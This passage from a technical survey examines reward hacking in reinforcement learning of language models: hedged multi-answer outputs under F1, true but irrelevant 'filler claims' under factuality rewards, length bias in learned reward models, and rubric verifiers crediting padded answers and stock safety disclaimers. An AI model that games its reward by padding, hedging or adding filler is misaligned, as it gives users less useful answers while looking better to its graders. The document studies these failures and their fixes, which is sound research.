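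The logarithmic penalty is usually the mildest, but when there is only one true label, predicting a second word reduces the accuracy reward to zero even if the first word is right, because $\log 1 = 0$. Training used groups of four rollouts, so if all four contain two or more words, they all get zero for accuracy and the model learns nothing about which words were better. The plain ratio avoids this problem, as would adding one to both counts before taking logarithms, which gives about 0.63 for one true label and two predicted words.

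The penalties didn't remove the habit everywhere. On tests of only whether a speaker's feeling is positive or negative, the trained model did slightly worse than its predecessor, partly because it still produced several fine-grained emotion words where one simple label was enough.

A similar problem has occurred in object detection, where models draw boxes around objects in images. In *VLM-R1* (2025), the reward was mean average precision, a standard detection score, and the model learned to draw far too many boxes. This score measures precision at the points in a ranked list where another correct box appears, so wrong boxes after the last correct one don't lower it. Adding a reward term that discouraged surplus boxes greatly reduced them and improved the benchmark results.

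*VideoSeg-R1* (2025), which trains a model to find objects in videos, builds the number of boxes into the reward. Each matched box adds $1/\max(W,n)$, where $W$ is the true number of boxes and $n$ is the number the model drew, so the total is the lower of precision and recall. Multiplying recall by the ratio penalty of Lian and colleagues gives the same total. An extra box does not lower the reward until $n$ exceeds $W$, after which the reward equals precision, which is stricter than F1.

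### Answers that hedge

A question-answering model can hedge by giving several possible answers, so that one of them is likely to match the reference. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models to answer questions with the help of a search engine, reports this behavior in early experiments. The reward was nominally an exact match with the reference answer, but the model wrote excessively long answers to raise the chance of including it. A strict exact match would reject such answers, so the check presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference.

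They switched to F1 over the words of the answer, which penalizes long answers but still rewards some hedging. Suppose the reference is a single word, and the model has one candidate that is right with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.4. Writing only the better candidate gives an expected F1 of 0.5. Writing both gives an F1 of 2/3 if either is right, for an expected score of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Hedging raises the expected score whenever the second candidate is more than half as likely to be right as the first. A strict exact match would score the hedged answer zero.

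Training results differ on whether F1 or exact match is the better reward. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found that, on Qwen2.5-7B, F1 made training less stable and answers about 18 percent longer. The model trained on exact match also scored higher on both exact match and F1. But *R1-Searcher* (2025) found that F1 gave better final results than exact match, which its developers thought too strict for open-ended questions. F1 also led to longer responses, although these may include the model's reasoning and searches as well as its answer. The two systems differ in too many ways to settle which reward is better, but exact match is probably safer against hedging when the reference covers every acceptable wording.

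A model can lengthen its answers without hedging. In *SanSi* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning began adding words to its short factual answers, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". Under one version of the reward, 17.5 percent of answers contained the reference plus further words, up from 2.0 percent before training. A grader accepted 95.6 percent of these longer answers as correct and classed 1.2 percent as hedged. Under every version of the reward, at most 0.7 percent of all answers were hedged.

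Word-level F1 can't make this distinction. "Dr. Socrates (1935)" shares two of its three words with the reference and scores 0.8. "Dr. Socrates, Scarface", which names two different films, also scores 0.8. In one of the *SanSi* runs, average F1 fell from 39.5 to 29.1 percent during training, while the share of answers graded correct stayed about the same, going from 37.0 to 37.5 percent.

Some questions do have several correct answers, and the user then needs a list. *A²Search* (2025) trains models on a mixture of such questions and questions with one answer. Its reward combines a fixed amount for finding at least one correct answer with an F1 score over whole answers, and $\alpha$ sets the F1 score's share. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the model quickly learned to list many answers. With 0.4, it settled on a moderate number, and with 0.8, it nearly always gave one.

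A hypothetical example shows why the weight matters so much. Suppose a question has one right answer. The model's best guess is right 60 percent of the time, and a list of ten guesses contains the right answer 90 percent of the time. A list that contains the right answer has an F1 of 2/11, or about 0.18.

| Weight on F1 | Expected reward, one answer | Expected reward, ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
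| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

At a weight of 0.2, the list of ten gets a clearly higher reward, although nine of its answers are wrong. A precision term is therefore not enough if another part of the reward counts hits and outweighs it. A high weight can favor giving too few answers. More than half of the training questions in *A²Search* had only one valid answer, so a model that always gave one answer did well on average, even though it left out correct answers to the others.

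### When the reference list is incomplete

Computing F1 requires a list of the wanted items, and any item not on that list counts as wrong. Suppose five facts would be good answers to a question, but the person who wrote the reference list thought of only three. A model that gives all five has a precision of 3/5 and an F1 of 0.75, while a model that gives only the three listed facts has an F1 of 1. Training then teaches the model to leave out two correct facts, or more generally to guess what the reference's writer would have listed.

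The 49 hand-labelled critiques offer weak evidence of this. When the scorer counted every argument, F1 misjudged more critiques than recall, perhaps because it penalised sound arguments that the human reviewer hadn't made. When Gemini 2.5 Pro counted only the decisive arguments, on which reviewers are more likely to agree, F1 and recall were both right in 45 cases. The sample is small, but limiting the list to items any good answer should contain seems a reasonable way to reduce the problem.

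Even where a question has a definite answer, the reference can be wrong or too narrow. Some of the chemistry tools query live databases whose contents change. The researchers had to drop 57 of their 1,623 training questions because the reference chains could no longer be reproduced. The version of the reward that also scored the final answer required the model to report each value exactly as the reference gave it. Only 57 percent of the numerical values matched exactly, although 92 percent were within 1 percent of the reference. That version was the least stable of the three F1 rewards.

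Reference lists also take a lot of work to write. Wang and colleagues trained on roughly 164,000 comparisons, of which about 36,000 had human critiques. For the rest, they trained another model to predict the reward. Its predictions became less accurate as the policy's critiques changed during training, so they had to keep updating it. *DeepResearcher* (2025) trains a system to answer questions by searching the web. It uses F1 because its questions have short reference answers, and notes that long-form answers might need something more sophisticated.

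Alternatively, Ryu and colleagues measure precision without a reference list by judging each sentence on its own. A sentence can then count as precise even if it covers nothing on the checklist used for recall. They also require the sentence to be necessary, because otherwise a model could add any number of true but irrelevant sentences and keep its precision high.

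## What happens when a factuality reward counts true statements?

A reader who asks for someone's biography wants several paragraphs of true statements, but nobody has a complete list of the facts the reader would welcome, so a scorer can't measure recall properly. It can still check each statement separately and count the true ones, but a model can then raise its score by adding true statements that don't answer the question.

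### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Most factuality scorers for long answers work in three steps. First, a language model splits the answer into claims that each state one checkable fact. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two claims, one about the place and one about the year. Software then searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence about each claim, and finally a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. If an answer contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, its precision is $F/T$.

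VeriScore, a widely used scorer of this kind, can take minutes to check one answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran its checks in parallel and cut the average time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, which is fast enough to score rollouts during training.

VeriScore doesn't check whether a claim is relevant. An earlier scorer, SAFE, did, but VeriScore's developers argued that this check discarded too many verifiable claims, according to Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*.

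### Why precision needs a term for detail

A reward based on precision alone favours stopping after one safe claim. Amatya and colleagues tested a model that had learned to answer in about one word. When asked for biographies, it made an average of 0.4 supported claims per answer, yet it had the highest precision of the six models they compared.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled ten answers to each question and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 percent, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

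Their reward for reinforcement learning therefore has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats a reference answer}]$$

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards detail, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. The third adds $\mu = 0.1$ if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer. The judge is the model as it was before training, which also writes the reference answer. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The researchers tried $\lambda = 0$, 0.01 and 0.1, and chose $\lambda = 0$ for their main model.

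The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that it also rewards detail. If every claim is true, the first term is 0.50 for one claim, 0.91 for ten and 0.98 for fifty. The reward therefore favours longer lists of true claims even when $\lambda$ is zero.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the model adds a claim that the evidence will support with probability $p$, and the judge's verdict stays the same. The first term becomes $(F+p)/(T+2)$ on average, and the detail term grows by $p\lambda\log\frac{F+2}{F+1}$. The expected reward rises if

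$$p > \frac{F/(T+1)}{1+\lambda\,(T+2)\log\frac{F+2}{F+1}}$$

For an answer with 10 supported claims out of 12, the threshold is as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Another claim raises the reward if |
|---|---|
| 0 | $p > 0.77$ |
| 0.01 | $p > 0.76$ |
| 0.1 | $p > 0.69$ |

With $\lambda = 0$, the threshold is $F/(T+1)$, which is always below 1 because $F$ can't exceed $T$. A positive $\lambda$ lowers it further. A claim that is certain to be true therefore always raises these two terms, regardless of its subject. In this example, such a claim adds about 0.016 to the reward with $\lambda = 0$ and about 0.025 with $\lambda = 0.1$.

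The logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the detail term grows by 0.0087 for the 11th supported claim and by 0.0010 for the 101st. But every supported claim still raises the term, which has no upper limit.

The logarithm also does little to make the model more selective in a long answer. As the answer grows, the detail bonus for each additional supported claim shrinks, but the penalty that an unsupported claim causes in the first term shrinks at about the same rate. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.69 for an answer with 10 supported claims out of 12, and 0.74 for one with 100 out of 120.

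### True claims about something else

In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer was detailed and precise, but almost none of it was about Wildes. Amatya and colleagues call such supported but irrelevant claims "filler claims".

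Filler helps most when the model knows little about the subject. Suppose a model writes ten claims about an obscure person and four are right. With $\lambda = 0$, the first term is 4/11, or 0.36. If the model adds twenty general facts that are each 98 percent likely to be right, the expected value rises to 0.76. If it then deletes the ten claims about the person, the expected value rises to 0.93.

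Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different versions of the reward and averaging the results over six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so a value below 50 means training made the answers worse overall.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
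|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$), relevance | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.1$), relevance | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

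With the precision term alone, total claims per answer fell from about 46 to 40, but the number of supported claims rose, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator. Adding the small detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, although one would expect a model that writes more to make more mistakes. The researchers found that the model had added general statements, which are easy to get right but less pertinent to the question. Judged only on precision and detail, this version would have looked like the best of the six, but it had the lowest win rate.

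The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50 percent, unless the detail term was large. The relevance term is worth at most 0.1. With $\lambda = 0$, an answer with 20 supported claims out of 20 already has a first term of 0.95, which can't exceed 1, so no amount of filler makes up for losing 0.1. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 12 needs ten more claims that are certain to be supported to make up for the loss, while an answer with 4 out of 10 needs only three. The relevance term should therefore deter filler much better on familiar subjects than on obscure ones.

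The results for individual question sets fit this only partly. On the Factory set, where the original model's precision was lowest, supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2 with the main model, but GPT-4o preferred the main model's answers only 47.1 percent of the time. This was the only set where its win rate was below 50 percent. On biographies, where the original model's precision was nearly as low, the win rate was 59.8 percent.

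### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reproduction of five methods for making language models more factual, including this one, which they call FactGRPO. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, then used each one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on the same prompts, including 495 requests for biographies and 253 fact-seeking instructions.

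None of the published results replicated in full. For FactGRPO, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the instructions, about a tenth of the published gains, and the number of supported claims fell slightly. But the researchers had the resources for only 400 training steps, 11 percent of the original number, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward barely changed during training. The run is therefore a poor test of both what the full method would achieve and how much filler it would eventually produce.

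Two of the model's answers show how the reward scores filler. Asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model said that it didn't know him, then described what garden designers do. The first term of the reward was 0.93. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it wrote about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Both answers come from a first run that omitted the relevance term by mistake, but that term could have changed the difference in reward between two answers by at most 0.1.

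Across the biographies, answers with more filler claims received higher rewards on average, both in the first run and in a second run that included the relevance term. In the second run, the judge preferred the model's answer about a third of the time, so the relevance term added only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it. A small term may need more training steps to have an effect, so this result is compatible with the 11-point gain in win rate that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report from a much longer run.

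For every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler. Filler is therefore already common in the outputs of such models, so a reward that favours it has many examples to reinforce. The results don't show that FactGRPO's reward caused more answers to contain filler, because its share on biographies was 36 percent, at the low end of the range.

A language model then labelled each claim as relevant or not, and the researchers recomputed precision using only the relevant claims. The table leaves out the model that answered in one word.

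| Model | Biographies, before | Biographies, after | Instructions, before | Instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |

On the instructions, FactGRPO dropped from first place to a tie for last. On biographies, it rose from third to first, while the original model fell from first to fourth. Most of these gaps are too small to be statistically reliable, so the table is better evidence that the ranking depends on whether the scorer checks relevance than that any one method is best.

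Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels matched, they agreed with the language model on 99 percent of the claims it had kept as relevant, but on only 55 percent of those it had removed. The true loss of precision is therefore smaller than the table shows, and the two-fifths figure is probably too high, because it also relies on the model's relevance labels. The researchers also confirmed 97 percent of the claims that VeriScore had accepted as supported. Better fact-checking would therefore do little to reduce filler, because nearly all of these claims are true.

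### Rewarding only answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed the binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR), which doesn't count claims. A language model checks the whole answer for contradictions with passages retrieved from the web. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

If the $i$-th claim has probability $q_i$ of contradicting the evidence, and the claims are independent, the expected reward is

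$$(1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_T)$$

If an answer is rewarded only when all its claims are true, each additional claim multiplies the expected reward by the probability that the claim is true. A claim that is sure to be true leaves the expected reward unchanged, and a doubtful one lowers it. Adding safe claims therefore can't offset an error, whereas it can when the reward is an average over claims. If each claim has an independent 5 percent chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims receives the reward 60 percent of the time, and an answer with 30 claims receives it 21 percent of the time.

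The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and, for comparison, with VeriScore. The hallucination rate for long answers is the share of claims that are wrong, and for short answers it is the share of questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, with a correction for length.

| | Original model | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
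|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Hallucination rate, short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

On biographies, binary RAR cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong. Its answers also became shorter on AlpacaEval without losing more often.

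The comparison probably understates how well a VeriScore reward can work. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, and the drop in its win rate resembles what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they left that term out. A comparison with the full three-term reward would have better tested whether an all-or-nothing score is necessary.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict. The model produced true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Like binary RAR, this reward checks for contradictions, but it averages over claims, so the averaging is the more likely cause of the less relevant statements.

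### The risk of saying too little

Binary RAR gives a model no extra reward for including facts. The checker's instructions do not count omissions as errors, and an honest "I don't know" earns the full reward. If this were the only reward, a model would do best with a very short or empty answer.

A separate penalty prevents this by keeping the policy close to the model it started from. When the researchers set that penalty too low, the model wrote short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Tripling the penalty fixed the problem. The reward therefore depends on the starting model for the right amount of detail, and on the developer to choose a penalty that preserves it.

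The model also learned to decline questions. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined 55.2 percent of the time when told it could. It mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly, so its accuracy on the ones it did answer rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 20.2 percent before training, so the model had not lost knowledge.

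This reward also has a problem with long answers on hard subjects. If each of 30 claims has a 10 percent chance of contradicting the evidence, only about 4 percent of answers are free of errors. In a group of eight rollouts, the number used in this experiment, all eight would fail about 70 percent of the time, and the model would learn nothing from the group. A rollout that does succeed is more likely to be one with fewer claims.

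### A second comparison, and two other approaches

Luo, Peng and colleagues (*Only Say What You Know*, 2026) trained five models with both kinds of reward as baselines for their own method. Their VeriScore reward included the detail and relevance terms. They scored answers with an F1 that combines precision with the number of supported claims, capped at an expected number for each set of questions.

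| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards scored within a point of each other on every model. Binary RAR's earlier success on biographies also wasn't replicated. With Qwen3-8B, Chen, Asai and colleagues had reduced the share of wrong claims from 76.2 to 45.8 percent, whereas Luo and colleagues measured a precision of 30.7 percent before training and 29.6 percent after. Different training questions or a different penalty for moving away from the starting model could explain the discrepancy, and researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. Still, the large effect of binary RAR needs confirmation.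 The F1 score doesn't measure relevance either, so it can't show which reward produced more filler.

In Luo and colleagues' method, the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before it writes the answer. They prepared the training examples by checking each step with VeriScore and having GPT-5 rewrite the answer to rely only on the reliable steps. The model learns by imitating these examples, so there is no count of true claims for it to increase. Precision rose from 60.2 to 70.8 percent for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-4B, the recall part of the score, which measures coverage, fell from 75.0 to 68.7, though further training on a larger model's predictions raised it to 73.1.

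Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, instead fix in advance which facts can earn credit for coverage. They sample eight answers to each question from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia, remove duplicates and unimportant items, and keep the remaining supported claims as a checklist. Part of the reward is the share of this checklist that an answer covers. A fact about garden designers in general would add nothing to this part unless it was on the checklist.

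Another part of Li and colleagues' reward, however, is the average truthfulness score of all the claims in the answer. A safe, irrelevant claim can still raise that average, just as it raises $F/(T+1)$. They also penalise excessive length, which limits how much filler the model can add but doesn't distinguish filler from useful detail.

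## Why do rewards for quality end up paying for length?

A developer can avoid counting claims by training a reward model on people's judgments of whole answers. But such a reward model usually has a length bias, so training the policy with it makes the policy's answers longer.

### How a reward model learns to score length

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two answers' scores gives the probability that people prefer the first:

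$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_1)-R(y_2))}}$$

Suppose the longer answer wins 60 percent of the pairs, and length is the only feature the reward model can use so far. The model then fits the labels best by scoring the longer answer $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, above the shorter one.

Reinforcement learning amplifies this small bias towards length. If the policy writes two equally good answers, GRPO gives the longer one an advantage of +1 and the shorter one −1, however small the gap between their scores. The update favours the longer answer every time, even though people preferred the shorter one in 40 percent of pairs.

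*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes length as a confounder, meaning that it correlates with the preferred answers but isn't the reason people preferred them. The paper notes that testing a reward model on held-out pairs may not reveal that the model relies on length, because length predicts the labels in those pairs too.

### How much of the improvement was length?

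*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in three settings, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and PPO. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, labelled by human preference; Stack has answers to technical questions, labelled by upvotes; and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated labels.

To separate length from other improvements, one study sorted outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bucket before and after training. If training had only made answers longer, the reward within each bucket would have stayed the same. Gains within buckets therefore come from other improvements, and the rest of the gain comes from outputs moving into longer, higher-scoring buckets.

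They also trained models on a reward that ignored everything except length:

$$R = 1-\left|\frac{T}{L}-1\right|$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L$ is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The win rates below come from a panel of language-model judges, which compared each model's answers with the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
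| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain from longer outputs | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

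Stack's share is probably lower because its outputs were already close to the length limit. On WebGPT and Stack, few outputs from before and after training fell into the same buckets, so those shares are less certain. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the WebGPT outputs much shorter. Length then accounted for about 85 percent of the gain on WebGPT, 44 percent on Stack and 81 percent on RLCD.

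The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one in all three settings. The last row of the table suggests that the judges did not simply favour long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, keeping the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers than length-only training, but those answers won little or no more often than the starting model's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer answers. When they removed the penalty, the win rate of the length-only reward fell to 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD, but hardly changed on Stack.

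The reward model relied surprisingly heavily on length on WebGPT, where always picking the longer answer is right only 55.7 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's confidence in its ranking of each training pair and found that it was low for most pairs. Most of the confident rankings favoured the longer answer, including most of the confident rankings that were wrong. Length seems to have been one of the few patterns the model could learn easily from noisy labels.

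### What happened when researchers tried to counter it

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the reinforcement learning and three to the reward model's training data. Each cell in the table shows the average token count and the win rate against standard PPO, where a win rate of 50 percent means equal quality.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
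| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger penalty for moving away | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| No updates on long outputs | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Pairs balanced by length | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Added mismatched pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
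| Only pairs with uncertain rankings | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

With the length penalty, the reward did not rise during training in two of the three settings, and stricter versions of the penalty made training less stable. If most of the available reward comes from length, a penalty that cancels that reward leaves the policy with little else to learn from.

None of the four changes to the reinforcement learning kept outputs as short as the starting model's, and all four lowered the reward model's scores. On WebGPT, though, rescaling the rewards nearly halved the length of the outputs, and the judges found them almost as good.

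Balancing the data, by discarding pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one, had the largest effect, but only on Stack. There it removed the correlation between reward and length, and the trained model wrote shorter answers than the starting model while beating standard PPO 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right on only 52.6 percent of pairs, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so the imbalance in the labels can't be its only cause.

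The mismatched pairs present the losing answer to one prompt as better than the winning answer to a different prompt. Losing answers are shorter on average, so these extra pairs probably taught the reward model that a longer answer can be worse. They reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy in any setting. But trained outputs became clearly shorter only on WebGPT, so halving the correlation was not enough to stop the growth.

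### Learning the length effect in order to discard it

Researchers can have the reward model learn the effect of length separately and then discard that part, instead of trying to hide length from the model. Shen and colleagues trained a large reward model alongside a much smaller one. They added noise to the small model's input so that it would learn crude patterns such as length, and used only the large model's score in reinforcement learning.

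Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put both parts into a single reward model with two outputs, or heads. One gives a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$, and their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. A further loss, which training tries to make small, separates them:

$$|\rho(r^Q, T)| - \rho(r^L, T)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another loss keeps the two heads from relying on the same internal features. The length head can then account for the part of people's choices that length predicts, so the quality head doesn't have to. During reinforcement learning, the developer uses only the quality score.

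In *ODIN*, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy on test pairs fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. An ordinary reward model was right 86.8 percent of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 39.3 percent of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. *ODIN* was right 82.4 and 45.4 percent of the time in those two cases.

An accuracy of 45.4 percent is an improvement but still worse than guessing. People chose the longer answer in 66 percent of these pairs, and the accuracy figures imply that *ODIN* scored it higher in about 73 percent, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary reward model. One possible reason is that training removed the correlation between score and length across batches containing many different prompts. A score can be unrelated to length across prompts and still be higher for the longer of two answers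 to the same prompt, and GRPO compares answers to the same prompt.

The trained policies still improved. The researchers compared the best score each method achieved at a given average length, and *ODIN* scored highest at lengths of 210 tokens or more. It also beat a plain penalty that subtracts a constant for every token, although the penalty did help.

### Why a straight line can miss the bias

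Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that their reward model's score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly. A plain length penalty does not fit this pattern, because it assumes that each extra token raises the biased score by the same amount.

A constant per-token penalty can't fully correct a length bias that levels off. Suppose the bias adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 per token removes the bias among short answers, but it also puts a 300-token answer 2 points below an equally good 100-token one. A penalty of 0.004 per token reduces that gap to 0.8 points but leaves more than half the bias among short answers.

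Setting the correlation between score and length to zero, as *ODIN* does, can also leave the score heavily dependent on length. Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can be zero for a score that rises with length and then falls.

FiMi-RM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, first trains an ordinary reward model with its bias intact. A small second network then learns to predict the reward model's score for each answer from length alone. Because this network can fit a curve, it captures the levelling off. Finally, the two models are trained alternately. The reward model learns to rank pairs correctly while making its scores uncorrelated with the curve, and the small network updates the curve to fit any bias that remains.

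The table shows accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, longer | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter | Gemma2-9B, longer | Gemma2-9B, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM came closest to equal accuracy on both kinds of pair, and its overall accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary model's. Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to label preference pairs and trained language models directly on the labels. With FiMi-RM's labels, the average answer from Qwen2.5-7B had 174 tokens instead of 254, and its length-corrected win rate rose from 58.6 to 62.2 percent.

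FiMi-RM wasn't tested in reinforcement learning. The tests either trained a policy on a fixed set of pairs or picked the best of eight samples, which gives a policy little chance to search for answers that the reward model overrates. In reinforcement learning, a policy could move to lengths where the fitted curve had few examples. The results are therefore good evidence that length bias is nonlinear, but weaker evidence that fitting the curve would prevent hacking.

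### Rubrics: strong graders and long answers

A rubric replaces the single quality score with a list of criteria written for each prompt, such as "lists at least three symptoms". A language model called the verifier checks whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Length isn't a criterion, so a rubric might seem to avoid length bias.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel, which took no part in training, consisted of three more capable models from different companies. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The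 strong verifier agreed with it on 92 percent of the criteria in each field.

Every 25 training steps, they measured exploitation by identifying the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Requiring all three to agree makes the estimate conservative.

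With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. By the end, the panel judged that most of what the policy was learning to get credit for was not in its answers. The medical rate rose by a similar amount in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to small policies. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 percent on science, with no upward trend.

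Most of the verifiers' mistakes involved partial or approximate matches. The verifiers credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that the answers never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. A policy can benefit from such mistakes by briefly mentioning many topics, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether verifiers were more likely to wrongly credit longer answers.

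Even the strong verifier did not prevent a second problem. On medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's for 78.4 percent. Their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show where the answers got worse:

| | Starting model | Trained with strong verifier |
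|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9 percent to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Such a rubric therefore works much like the recall reward in the chemistry experiment.

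During training, the answers met a growing share of the criteria that required them to contain something, rising from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, and a slightly smaller share of those that required them to avoid something. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. A stock sentence telling the reader to see a doctor can meet such a criterion on almost any medical question.

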